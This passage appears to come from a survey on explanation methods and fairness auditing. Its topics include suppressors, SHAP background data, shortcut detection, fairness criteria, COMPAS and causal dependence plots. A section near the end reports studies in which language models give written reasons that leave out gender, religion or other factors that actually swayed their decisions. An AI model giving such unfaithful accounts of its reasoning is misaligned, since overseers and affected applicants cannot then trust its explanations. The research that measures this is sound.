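M plots give X₂ zero because they use the correlations in the data. For the same reason, they show a difference between groups in the lending model even though group is not an input. Another method, Pattern, scores each feature of a linear model by its covariance with the model's output, as in the last row of the table. It gives the right answer there because the output equals Y. In the lending model, income varies with the model's output but not with repayment, so Pattern would give income a non-zero score and violate the property.

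*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It takes the coefficients from a local surrogate such as LIME and measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among nearby training cases. In the paper's example, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slope of this product in x₃ is s₁ − s₂, so a local linear explanation usually gives the suppressor x₃ a non-zero score. PatternLocal reduces that score to almost zero.

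PatternLocal also consistently outperformed other methods on image benchmarks with known answers, but it needs the training data and enough cases near the one being explained. The proof for the example assumes that giving nearby cases more weight leaves the correlations between features unchanged. But in a very narrow neighbourhood the features are almost uncorrelated, so the correction does very little.

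Suppressors work through correlation, so another idea is to remove the correlation before training. Whitening replaces the features with linear combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five whitening transformations, one of them approximate, with 16 attribution methods. The models had to tell T-shapes from L-shapes in images of 64 pixels, so the pixels that an explanation should highlight were known.

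On average, three of the transformations made explanations almost as accurate as on uncorrelated backgrounds, but the gains varied between attribution methods and models. In the theory for two features, only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the other features cannot predict, removed the suppressor completely. In the example above, it turns X₁ into Y, so the model no longer needs X₂. But on the images, partial regression was one of the two least effective transformations.

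Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection. When there are more underlying signals than features, whitening has to mix relevant and irrelevant signals, which can make explanations worse. It is also of little use to someone auditing a finished model, because Clark and colleagues trained a new model for each transformation.

### The data behind the explanation

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers to show how an unrepresentative sample can mislead an auditor. In the simulation, experience rises with age, at a different rate for each gender, and more experience improves the chance of an interview. Age also affects that chance directly, raising it for one gender and lowering it for the other. Only 42% of the job seekers apply, 23% of one gender and 63% of the other. The partial dependence curve for experience changed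 when the data included only applicants.

Hansen and Loftus fitted one model to the applicants and another to the whole population, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of background data. Both models had experience as their only input. The partial dependence curve of a one-feature model is the model itself, so the whole difference between the curves came from training.

Background data can also change a curve when the model stays the same. Suppose a model's score rises by 1 point per decade of age for one gender and falls by 1 point for the other, and the genders are equally common among job seekers. The partial dependence on age, computed from all job seekers, is flat. If 63% of the first gender and 23% of the second apply, the first makes up 73% of applicants, and the curve computed from applicants rises by 0.47 points per decade. An auditor who saw only applicants would report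 that the model favours older people, even though its score falls with age for the second gender.

The choice of a single reference case can matter even more. For f = x₁x₂ and a case with both features equal to 1, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows that Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5 when the reference is (0, 0), but gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1 when the reference is (1, 0). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point.

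Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background distribution as part of what SHAP measures. They explained one confident credit refusal twice, each time with a sample of 100 background rows, and the two lists of top three features shared no features. The software also sampled coalitions of features at random, so the background rows may not account for all of the difference. Summarising the background data as a few cluster centres made repeated runs agree more closely, but the results could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

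According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training data instead of the full dataset as background makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) avoids distant background data by drawing replacement values from a small region around the case. It then measures how much fixing each feature reduces the variance of the output. This makes the explanation local, but a reduction in variance does not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

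### Distribution shift

After deployment, a model often receives cases that differ from its training data. A linear model's marginal SHAP values depend on how far each feature is from its background mean, so they can change when the new cases have different feature values or when the analyst updates the background data.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which f = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so monitoring only the predictions would miss the shift. With the training data as background, the average SHAP values change from 0 for both features to +1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. If the analyst uses the new data as background instead, both averages are 0 and don't reveal the shift.

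Mougan and colleagues propose training a classifier to distinguish the SHAP values of new cases from those of old ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no detectable shift. In one test, the target was the product of two features plus noise, and the correlation between the features rose from 0 to 0.2. Comparing the distribution of each feature separately revealed no shift, but the SHAP values clearly differed. This shows an advantage over checking features one at a time. It doesn't show an advantage over checking predictions, because their average should also have risen from about 0 to 0.2.

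Neither check can detect a change that affects only the target. If neighbourhood stopped predicting repayment, the lender's formula and every SHAP value would stay the same. The lender would find out only from new repayment records.

### Searching for shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the target in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the name comes from a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Testing on held-out data does not expose a shortcut if those data contain the same cue, as happened with the newsgroup classifier.

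Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a well-known example in a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They used LRP to draw heatmaps for a classifier that recognised horses. For some pictures, the heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

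They also used a method called SpRAy to group heatmaps automatically. With it, they found that another model recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image, which they had missed when looking through the heatmaps themselves.

The horse example became a standard argument for heatmaps. To test whether it generalises, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs under three conditions. A watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, on half of each, or on no images. Networks trained under the first condition learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, and their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

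All five attribution methods tested, including LRP with the original settings, highlighted the watermark under every condition. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variance in the importance assigned to the watermark area, while the training condition explained at most 3%. The heatmaps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that doesn't use the model.

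So a bright tag in a heatmap is poor evidence that a model has learned to associate the tag with an answer. The heatmaps may still have been accurate, because watermarks did affect the outputs of networks trained on images without them. Those networks' score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had a watermark. The conclusion about the horse classifier still stands, because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag's effect by cutting it out of images and pasting it into others.

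Those researchers could test the tag because they had noticed it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when nobody suspects a cue, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images in one class. They called a model flawed if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

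They then compared heatmaps of images containing the tag with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. For Integrated Gradients, the similarity (1 means identical) was:

| Task | Flawed model | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the heatmap gives almost no indication of which model relies on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

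Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, three of the four attribution methods produced heatmaps that were only weakly similar between flawed and normal models. But a practitioner usually has no normal model for comparison, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

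Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 to 5. The flawed model's median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, even when participants had not been warned about possible cues. The explanations made people more hesitant to recommend the model but did not lead them to reject it. Only one group, which had been warned and used TCAV, gave a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a model responds to a concept that the user supplies, so it can only test for cues the user already suspects.

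Newer work tries to automate the search for unknown cues. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. Its method looks for concepts that recur across explanations. It clearly named three of these shortcuts, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. These results are better than those for heatmaps, but the researchers chose the sounds, and real shortcuts may be harder to name.

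The evidence for images is less encouraging. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used SpRAy to label images by whether they contained a misleading cue, because many methods for correcting a model need these labels. SpRAy worked less well when features were complex or when very few images broke the usual link between the cue and the class. Corrections based on explanations generally worked better than the alternatives, and the most consistent one added counterfactual images to the training data. But the validation data also had very few images that broke the link, so it was hard to tell reliably which correction had worked.

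## Detecting unfair treatment

The watermark experiments showed how hard it is to find a cue that nobody suspects. Discrimination law at least lists the characteristics to look for, such as race and sex. An auditor can still miss the influence of these characteristics, because a model can treat groups very differently without receiving them as inputs.

### What counts as unfair

Direct discrimination refers explicitly to a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination applies a seemingly neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage. Goethals notes in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (2024) that indirect discrimination is harder to detect. The lending formula I + 2Z does not discriminate directly, because it does not contain group membership A. Whether it discriminates indirectly depends partly on whether the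 lender can justify using the neighbourhood flag Z.

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, call a variable that transmits a group difference an explaining variable if its use is justifiable and a proxy if it is not. This distinction depends on what the decision is for, so no statistic can establish it. In 1973, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but within each department the rates for men and women were about the same. The choice of department might justify the overall difference, whereas a home address usually can't justify a difference in hiring.

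Researchers have turned several ideas of fairness into formulas. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay:

- Unawareness: the formula does not use A.
- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equal error rates, or equalised odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1. Equal opportunity requires this only for y = 1.
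- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1), and the same for Ŷ = 0.

With normally distributed incomes (mean 3, standard deviation 1) and the repayment rates from the first section, the lending model gives:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among all applicants | 70% | 30% |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 70% | 30% |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 70% | 30% |
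| Would repay, among those approved | 90% | 70% |

The model satisfies unawareness but fails every other criterion. The first three rows are identical because, within each group, repayment is unrelated to income or neighbourhood.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, added a causal criterion. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and group a, and for every other group a′,

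P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The causal counterfactual Ŷ_{A←a}(U) is the decision that a person with background variables U would receive as a member of group a. The lending model is not counterfactually fair to the rejected applicant, who would have had a 75% chance of approval as a member of group 0. It treats applicants with incomes below 2, or of 4 or more, the same whichever group they belong to, because their neighbourhood cannot change the decision.

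The simplest way to satisfy the criterion is to use only variables that A does not affect, which here leaves only income. Scoring on income alone also achieves demographic parity and equal error rates, but income doesn't predict repayment in this example, so the lender would do no better than approving people at random. Predictive parity still fails, since 90% of one group and 70% of the other repay. Kusner and colleagues cite a proof that equal opportunity and predictive parity cannot both hold when the outcome is associated with group, unless the prediction determines the outcome.

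Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model. Goethals objects that the model's assumptions cannot be tested and that discrimination law in several countries does not require a causal link to the protected attribute. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone has to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. If the attribute is race, it is far from obvious what else about a person's life should change with it.

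Researchers also disagree about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

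To see why the modification is needed, suppose a lender approves members of group 0 with incomes of at least 4 and members of group 1 with incomes of at most 2. It approves 16% of each group, so demographic parity holds, but someone with an income of 5 would get the loan in group 0 but not in group 1. Rosenblatt's remedy is to preserve the order of individuals within each group. The reverse implication requires group membership to be unrelated to the background variables. This is true in the lending model but can be false in data on people who chose to apply.

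### Reading the protected attribute's score

The most direct explanation-based test measures how much of a model's prediction is attributed to the protected attribute. In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020) compute the attribute's SHAP value for every case, average the absolute values, and compare the result with a baseline in which they shuffle the attribute. They treat an average well above zero as a violation of demographic parity.

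The lending model approves 70% of one group and 30% of the other, yet it passes this test when the test uses marginal SHAP values, because those are 0 for A. Conditional SHAP values would reveal the problem here, since they are −0.3 for group 1 and +0.3 for group 0.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which even conditional SHAP values miss a difference between groups. Let x₁ be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, let the protected attribute be x₁², and let the model's score be x₁. The average score is 0 in each group, and both kinds of SHAP value are zero for the protected attribute. But a lender that approved scores of 2 or more would approve half of the group with x₁² = 4 and nobody in the other group.

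### Splitting a gap among the inputs

Auditors can instead start from the gap in average predictions between groups and ask which features contribute to it. Scott Lundberg proposed a way to do this with SHAP in 2020. The analyst averages each feature's SHAP values within each group and subtracts one average from the other. Because SHAP values add up to the prediction, these differences add up to the gap.

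In the lending model, the average marginal SHAP value of neighbourhood is +0.6 in group 0 and −0.6 in group 1, so marginal SHAP attributes the whole 1.2 gap in average scores to neighbourhood. If the analyst explains decisions instead of scores, it also attributes the entire gap of 41 percentage points in approval rates to neighbourhood. Conditional SHAP values split the gap in scores equally, with 0.6 for neighbourhood and 0.6 for group. The marginal split is more useful to someone deciding which part of the formula to change.

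Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick's quantitative input influence, from 2016, answers a similar question by experiment:

1. Choose a quantity of interest, such as the difference in approval rates between groups.
2. Replace one input with random draws from its overall distribution, independent of everything else.
3. Recompute the quantity. The change is the input's influence.
4. Repeat for sets of inputs, and use Shapley values to divide their joint influence.

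In the motivating example, a moving company uses hiring software, and its applicants' sex is correlated with their ability to lift heavy weights. Randomising sex and lifting ability separately can show which of the two the software uses, whereas their correlations with the hiring decisions can't. In the lending model, randomising neighbourhood eliminates the gap, while randomising income or group leaves it unchanged. As with permutation importance, the random draws can create combinations of values that never occur.

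Step 4 matters when influences cancel out. Suppose the lender adds a second flag, W, also worth 2 points. W is 1 for 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1, and is unrelated to Z within each group. Scores now have the same distribution in both groups. Randomising Z alone would put group 1 ahead by 1.2 points, while randomising both flags would leave no gap. SHAP splits the zero gap into +1.2 for Z and −1.2 for W.

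### Comparing whole distributions of explanations

Mougan and colleagues think that a model with such cancelling influences can still violate equal treatment. They define equal treatment to mean that the model's explanations, taken together, are independent of the protected attribute. Equal treatment implies demographic parity, because the prediction is the sum of the SHAP values plus a constant, but the converse is false. Their test works like the detector for distribution shift in the previous section, except that the classifier, or "inspector", learns to predict the protected attribute from the SHAP values of the other features. On separate data, the analyst measures how often the inspector ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and tests whether this rate differs from the 0.5 expected by chance.

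In the original lending model, the best inspector reaches 0.80, compared with 0.75 for one that uses only the model's score. When the lender adds W, the inspector that uses only the score falls to 0.5, while the one that uses the SHAP values reaches 0.90.

Mougan and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with a feature correlated with the protected attribute. When the model used that feature, their inspector detected it. When the target did not depend on the feature, the inspector stayed near 0.5, but inspectors given the raw inputs produced a false alarm. On US census data, the SHAP inspectors separated racial groups better than inspectors given only predicted incomes, and education contributed much more than working hours.

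The inspector's inputs exclude the protected attribute's own SHAP value, so auditors need a separate check for direct use of that attribute. "Equal treatment" is also a demanding standard. For an additive formula, a feature's marginal SHAP value is a rescaled version of its contribution, so the model fails the test whenever it uses a feature that differs between the groups, however relevant that feature is. For example, if one group has more education, a model that rewards education by the same rule for everyone still fails.

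Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, avoid this by comparing explanations only between people with the same task-relevant features:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x_rel, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x_rel, A = b)

E(X) is the explanation and X_rel contains the relevant features. The lending model fails if X_rel contains only income, but passes if it also contains neighbourhood. To apply the formula, the auditor therefore still has to decide whether the lender may use neighbourhood.

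### Comparing counterfactuals between groups

Counterfactual explanations describe decisions instead of scores, which makes them a natural choice for discrimination cases. PreCoF, a method by Goethals, Martens and Calders that forms a chapter of Goethals's thesis, uses them in two ways. To find explicit bias, the analyst counts the people whose unfavourable decision would change if only their protected attribute changed. To find implicit bias, the analyst trains a model without that attribute and then:

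1. Takes every person with an unfavourable decision.
2. Tries a set of standard values for each feature, one feature at a time.
3. Records which features can reverse the decision on their own.
4. Subtracts the share of such people in the unprotected group from the share in the protected group.

Among rejected applicants, 77% of group 1 and 46% of group 0 would get the loan if their neighbourhood alone changed, so the PreCoF score for neighbourhood is 31 percentage points. All rejected applicants in both groups would get the loan with a high enough income, so the score for income is 0.

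On census data, the explanation "if you had been a man, the model would have predicted a high income" appeared 13 times, and the reverse only once. Removing sex from the training data did not help. The model still predicted high incomes for 24.2% of men, while the share for women fell from 7.3% to 7.1%. PreCoF then identified marital status as the main difference between women's and men's explanations. Removing marital status as well reduced the gap only from 17.1 to 16.8 percentage points, probably because other features, such as being a husband, carry much of the same information.

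PreCoF can miss a proxy when several features duplicate it. If the lender replaced 2Z with two identical flags worth 1 point each, changing one of them would not reverse the applicant's rejection. Goethals reasonably presents the method as a way to inform debate about which features are acceptable.

A related measure is burden, the average distance between people with an unfavourable decision and their counterfactuals. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou et al., 2024) describes how researchers compare it across groups. If only income can change, rejected lending applicants need on average 1.25 more income in group 1 and 0.96 more in group 0. Burden shows that one group needs larger changes to get a favourable decision, but unlike PreCoF it does not show which feature is responsible.

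### From a score of zero to a fair model

A company that defends its model with an explanation usually relies on an argument like this:

1. The explanation gives the protected attribute a score of zero.
2. The model therefore does not use the attribute.
3. The model therefore does not treat the groups differently.
4. Its decisions are therefore fair.

The first step means little if the attribute was not among the features being explained. A lender whose software never receives A can truthfully present a complete list of SHAP values that does not include race.

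The step from 1 to 2 can fail even when the attribute is on the list. In the four-by-four grid from the section on attribution scores, the only feature that affected the output in real cases had a SHAP value of zero in all of them. The owner of a biased model can also manipulate its explanations to hide the bias. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) cites research in which such manipulation is impossible to detect.

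The lending model and the census data both show that the step from 2 to 3 fails when there are proxies. Suppressor variables add to the problem, because a model may have to use the protected attribute to treat groups alike. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer predicting accidents. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

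For example, let aggression U have variance 1, let race A be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the preference for red cars be X = U + A. If accidents depend only on U, the best model with both inputs is X − A, which equals U and predicts the same average for both races. This model is counterfactually fair, even though the suppressor A has a non-zero SHAP value. Without A, the best linear model gives X a weight of 0.8, and the average prediction is 0.8 higher for the race that prefers red cars. Removing race from the inputs therefore creates the disparity. An auditor who looked only for a non-zero attribution to race would reject the fair model and accept the unfair one.

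The last step, from 3 to 4, assumes that the target is a fair measure of what people deserve or need. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Districts with more police have more arrests, so residents of different districts have different records even when they break the law at the same rate. Equalizing error rates measured against those records would not correct this.

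### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
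| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high risk | 63% | 59% |
| Reoffended, among all defendants | 51% | 39% |

The first two rows show that error rates were far from equal. The developer, then called Northpointe, replied that a given rating meant about the same thing for both groups, which is roughly what the third row shows. Alexandra Chouldechova derived an identity that connects the rows:

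FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the error rates in the first two rows, PPV is the third row, and p is the fourth. If white defendants had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their false positive rate would be 27%, compared with 45% for black defendants. Much of the gap therefore follows from the different rates of recorded reoffending. The gap still harms the people wrongly rated as dangerous, and the recorded rates depend on policing.

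The questionnaire behind COMPAS has 137 questions, none about race. ProPublica fitted a regression that accounted for age, sex, criminal history and later offences, and still found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score.

Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in 2020 that the data contradict this analysis's assumptions about age. They found that the relationship between COMPAS scores and age is a curve, although the developer had described it as linear. After they subtracted their estimate of this curve, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

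If a regression models age incorrectly, the error can look like an effect of race. Suppose a score falls by half a point for each year of age up to 25 and depends on nothing else, and that among defendants under 25, the average age is 21 for black defendants and 23 for white defendants. A regression that treats everyone under 25 alike will find a one-point difference by race in that age group.

Explanation methods have not resolved the dispute. Jain and colleagues trained boosted trees to imitate COMPAS ratings, with race as an input. The mean absolute SHAP value of race was 0.05, compared with 0.01 for shuffled race, and they concluded that the model violated demographic parity. But these values describe the imitation, which had only a few of the inputs that COMPAS uses. If race correlates with answers missing from the public data, the imitation will use race in their place.

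There is therefore strong evidence that COMPAS has unequal error rates, but weak evidence that it responds to race after accounting for age and criminal history. Neither finding shows whether a court should accept criminal history as a reason for the difference, since that history also reflects where the police make arrests.

### Language models that explain themselves

Asking a language model for its reasons is easier than computing Shapley values, but its answer may leave out what influenced the decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the woman, now 54, in 70%. The explanations cited age, traits and skills, but none mentioned gender.

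To measure such omissions, Matton and colleagues:

1. Had a second language model list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. Had it rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed.
3. Collected 50 answers to each version, and measured how far the distribution of answers moved (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The average over rewrites is the concept's causal effect.
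4. Counted how often the explanations implied that the concept had mattered.
5. Calculated the correlation between the last two quantities across concepts. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the order may be due to chance, and the individual results are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always declined to choose. GPT-4o's explanations cited the ambiguity of the question, but when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that the explanations do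 not mention. GPT-3.5's explanations more often left out the influence of social bias itself, so its omissions were arguably more harmful even though it had the highest score.

Matton and colleagues tested older models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. They automated both the search for influences and the test. A language model proposes concepts that might affect decisions and writes paired versions of each application, and the system counts how many decisions flip in each direction. It reports a concept if, after correction for multiple tests, significantly more decisions flip one way than the other, and if the tested model cites the concept in its written reasoning in at most 30% of the flipped cases.

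Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where this change flipped its decision. In hiring, the effects of gender or race that models didn't mention were typically 3 to 5 percentage points. Every unmentioned effect in the main results favoured women or minorities. Grok 4.1 Fast had few unmentioned effects, partly because it mentioned demographic details much more often.

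To test the system, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to follow particular biases. The system found 85% of the biases the model was told to hide and never reported one that the model disclosed. It can miss any influence that neither a person nor the concept-generating language model proposes testing. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean only a systematic shift in decisions, which need not be unfair.

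The direction of such effects does not generalise. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in a Singaporean setting. Languages still indicated ethnicity and hobbies indicated gender, so they worked as proxies, much like the neighbourhood flag. Résumés associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did better than those associated with Malay and Indian women. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the differences, and increased them in some models.

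*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared sets of Indian names that differed in social group and gender. It found 29 significant differences for one model, Nemotron, and none for three others, but warns that those three may not be neutral. With approval rates near 50%, an auditor comparing two separate groups needs about 4,400 applicants in each for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3 percentage points. Comparing paired versions of the same application usually requires fewer, because everything else about the applicant stays the same.

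### Audits from outside

These studies needed only to submit applications and read the answers. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, argue that such black-box access is enough for many purposes. It protects trade secrets, works on any kind of model, and still works after the company changes its software. Social scientists have long used the same approach. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

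Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the legal presumption, for instance that the company complies, and the auditor must produce enough evidence to reject it. They accept that an auditor cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries, and that queries may not provide the evidence a victim needs in court.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. According to Cen and Alur's summary, they argued that auditors with only this access struggle to form a general picture of a system from queries, cannot study its components separately, can be misled by simple tests, must rely on weak explanation methods, and cannot suggest remedies.

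mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a practising auditor, rejects all five objections. Auditors should decide whether something is going wrong, and leave finding the cause to the engineers who repair it. Explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense", so an auditor should measure harm instead. As for misleading results, the reasoning inside a model doesn't matter as long as the model consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

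The lending example supports much of this. Counting approvals reveals the difference between 70% and 30% without any explanation. The argument is weaker for the version with the second flag W, which passes a test of demographic parity only because two influences happen to cancel. If W later became equally common in both groups, the gap of 1.2 would return. An auditor who knew the formula could have predicted this, but one who relied on outcomes would have to keep testing. mathbabe recommends constant monitoring, but those audits also use all the historical records available, often supplied by the company, which is more access than Cen and Alur's definition allows.

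Le Merrer and Tredan raise a different problem, which is that much research on audits assumes a company will answer truthfully even though it has an interest in passing. They recommend a "grey-box" approach, in which the company discloses some facts about its model and an authority has the legal power to verify them. They would keep disclosures to a minimum, because methods tailored to one model are costly to maintain and each fact an audit relies on gives the company another chance to mislead.

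How much access an auditor needs therefore depends on the accusation. Queries or decision records can show that groups receive different decisions. Queries can also show whether a deployed model responds to race when the rest of the application stays the same. To show why it responds, or that the company really uses the audited model, the auditor needs information that only the company has. With COMPAS, the formula and its inputs would have settled whether the score uses race, but not which error rates should be equal.

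## Causal effects on a prediction and on the outcome

An auditor who has the lender's full formula, I + 2Z, still needs a causal graph of the inputs to estimate how group membership A affects scores through the neighbourhood flag Z. Estimating the effect on a real outcome, such as whether an applicant repays, requires further assumptions.

### Causal dependence plots

Loftus and colleagues proposed causal dependence plots for effects on the prediction. The analyst starts from a structural causal model of the inputs and adds the prediction as one more variable, with the trained model f as its equation. The procedure is then:

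1. Choose a feature X and a grid of values for it.
2. For each row of data, work out the background variables from the observed values.
3. For each grid value x, apply do(X = x) and recompute the features downstream of X, using the row's own background variables.
4. Query the model on the resulting values.
5. Draw one curve per row, and average the curves.

Which effect the plot shows depends on how the analyst treats the downstream features in step 3. Let mᵢ be the observed values of those features in row i, Mᵢ(x) the values they would take after do(X = x), and wᵢ the values of all the other inputs.

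| Version | Query for row i | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Total | f(x, Mᵢ(x), wᵢ) | X changes and everything downstream responds |
| Natural direct | f(x, mᵢ, wᵢ) | X changes, but downstream features keep their observed values |
| Natural indirect | f(xᵢ, Mᵢ(x), wᵢ) | downstream features respond, but the model still receives the old X |
| Partially controlled | f(x, c, Mᵢ(x, c), wᵢ) | chosen features stay at fixed values c, and the rest respond |

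Partial dependence is the average of the natural direct version. Intervening on X can change only X and the features downstream of it. The direct version puts the downstream features back to their observed values, so the row enters the model with only X changed, to x. An ICE curve uses the same altered row, so the individual curves are identical and so are their averages. This proof doesn't use any facts about the graph, so partial dependence shows the natural direct effect on the prediction even when the causal structure is unknown.

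The salary simulation from the first section makes the differences concrete. Parental income P is uniform between 0 and 1.5, school funding is F = 2P³ plus noise, and graduates' starting salary is S = F − P² plus noise. Suppose that a model has learned the salary equation exactly, so f = F − P². One row has P = 1 and F = 2.3, which is 0.3 more funding than 2P³, and the model predicts a salary of 1.3. If parental income were 0.5 instead, the three main versions would give:

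| Version | P in the query | F in the query | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.5 | 2 × 0.5³ + 0.3 = 0.55 | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| Natural direct | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.05 | +0.75 |
| Natural indirect | 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −1.75 |

The direct and indirect changes add up to the total here because P and F do not interact in the formula. Averaged over all rows, the total curve is 2p³ − p², which dips slightly until p = 1/3 and then climbs to 4.5. The direct curve is 1.69 − p², which falls throughout. For most families, a real increase in parental income would raise the predicted salary, but a reader of the partial dependence plot would conclude that higher income lowers it.

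Loftus and colleagues drew the same plots for models trained on the simulated data. A linear model's total curve was bent because funding depends on the cube of income. For a random forest, the partial dependence curve rose only slightly, especially below P = 1, while the total curve rose clearly and was closer to the true total effect. Accumulated local effects and SHAP plots looked much like partial dependence.

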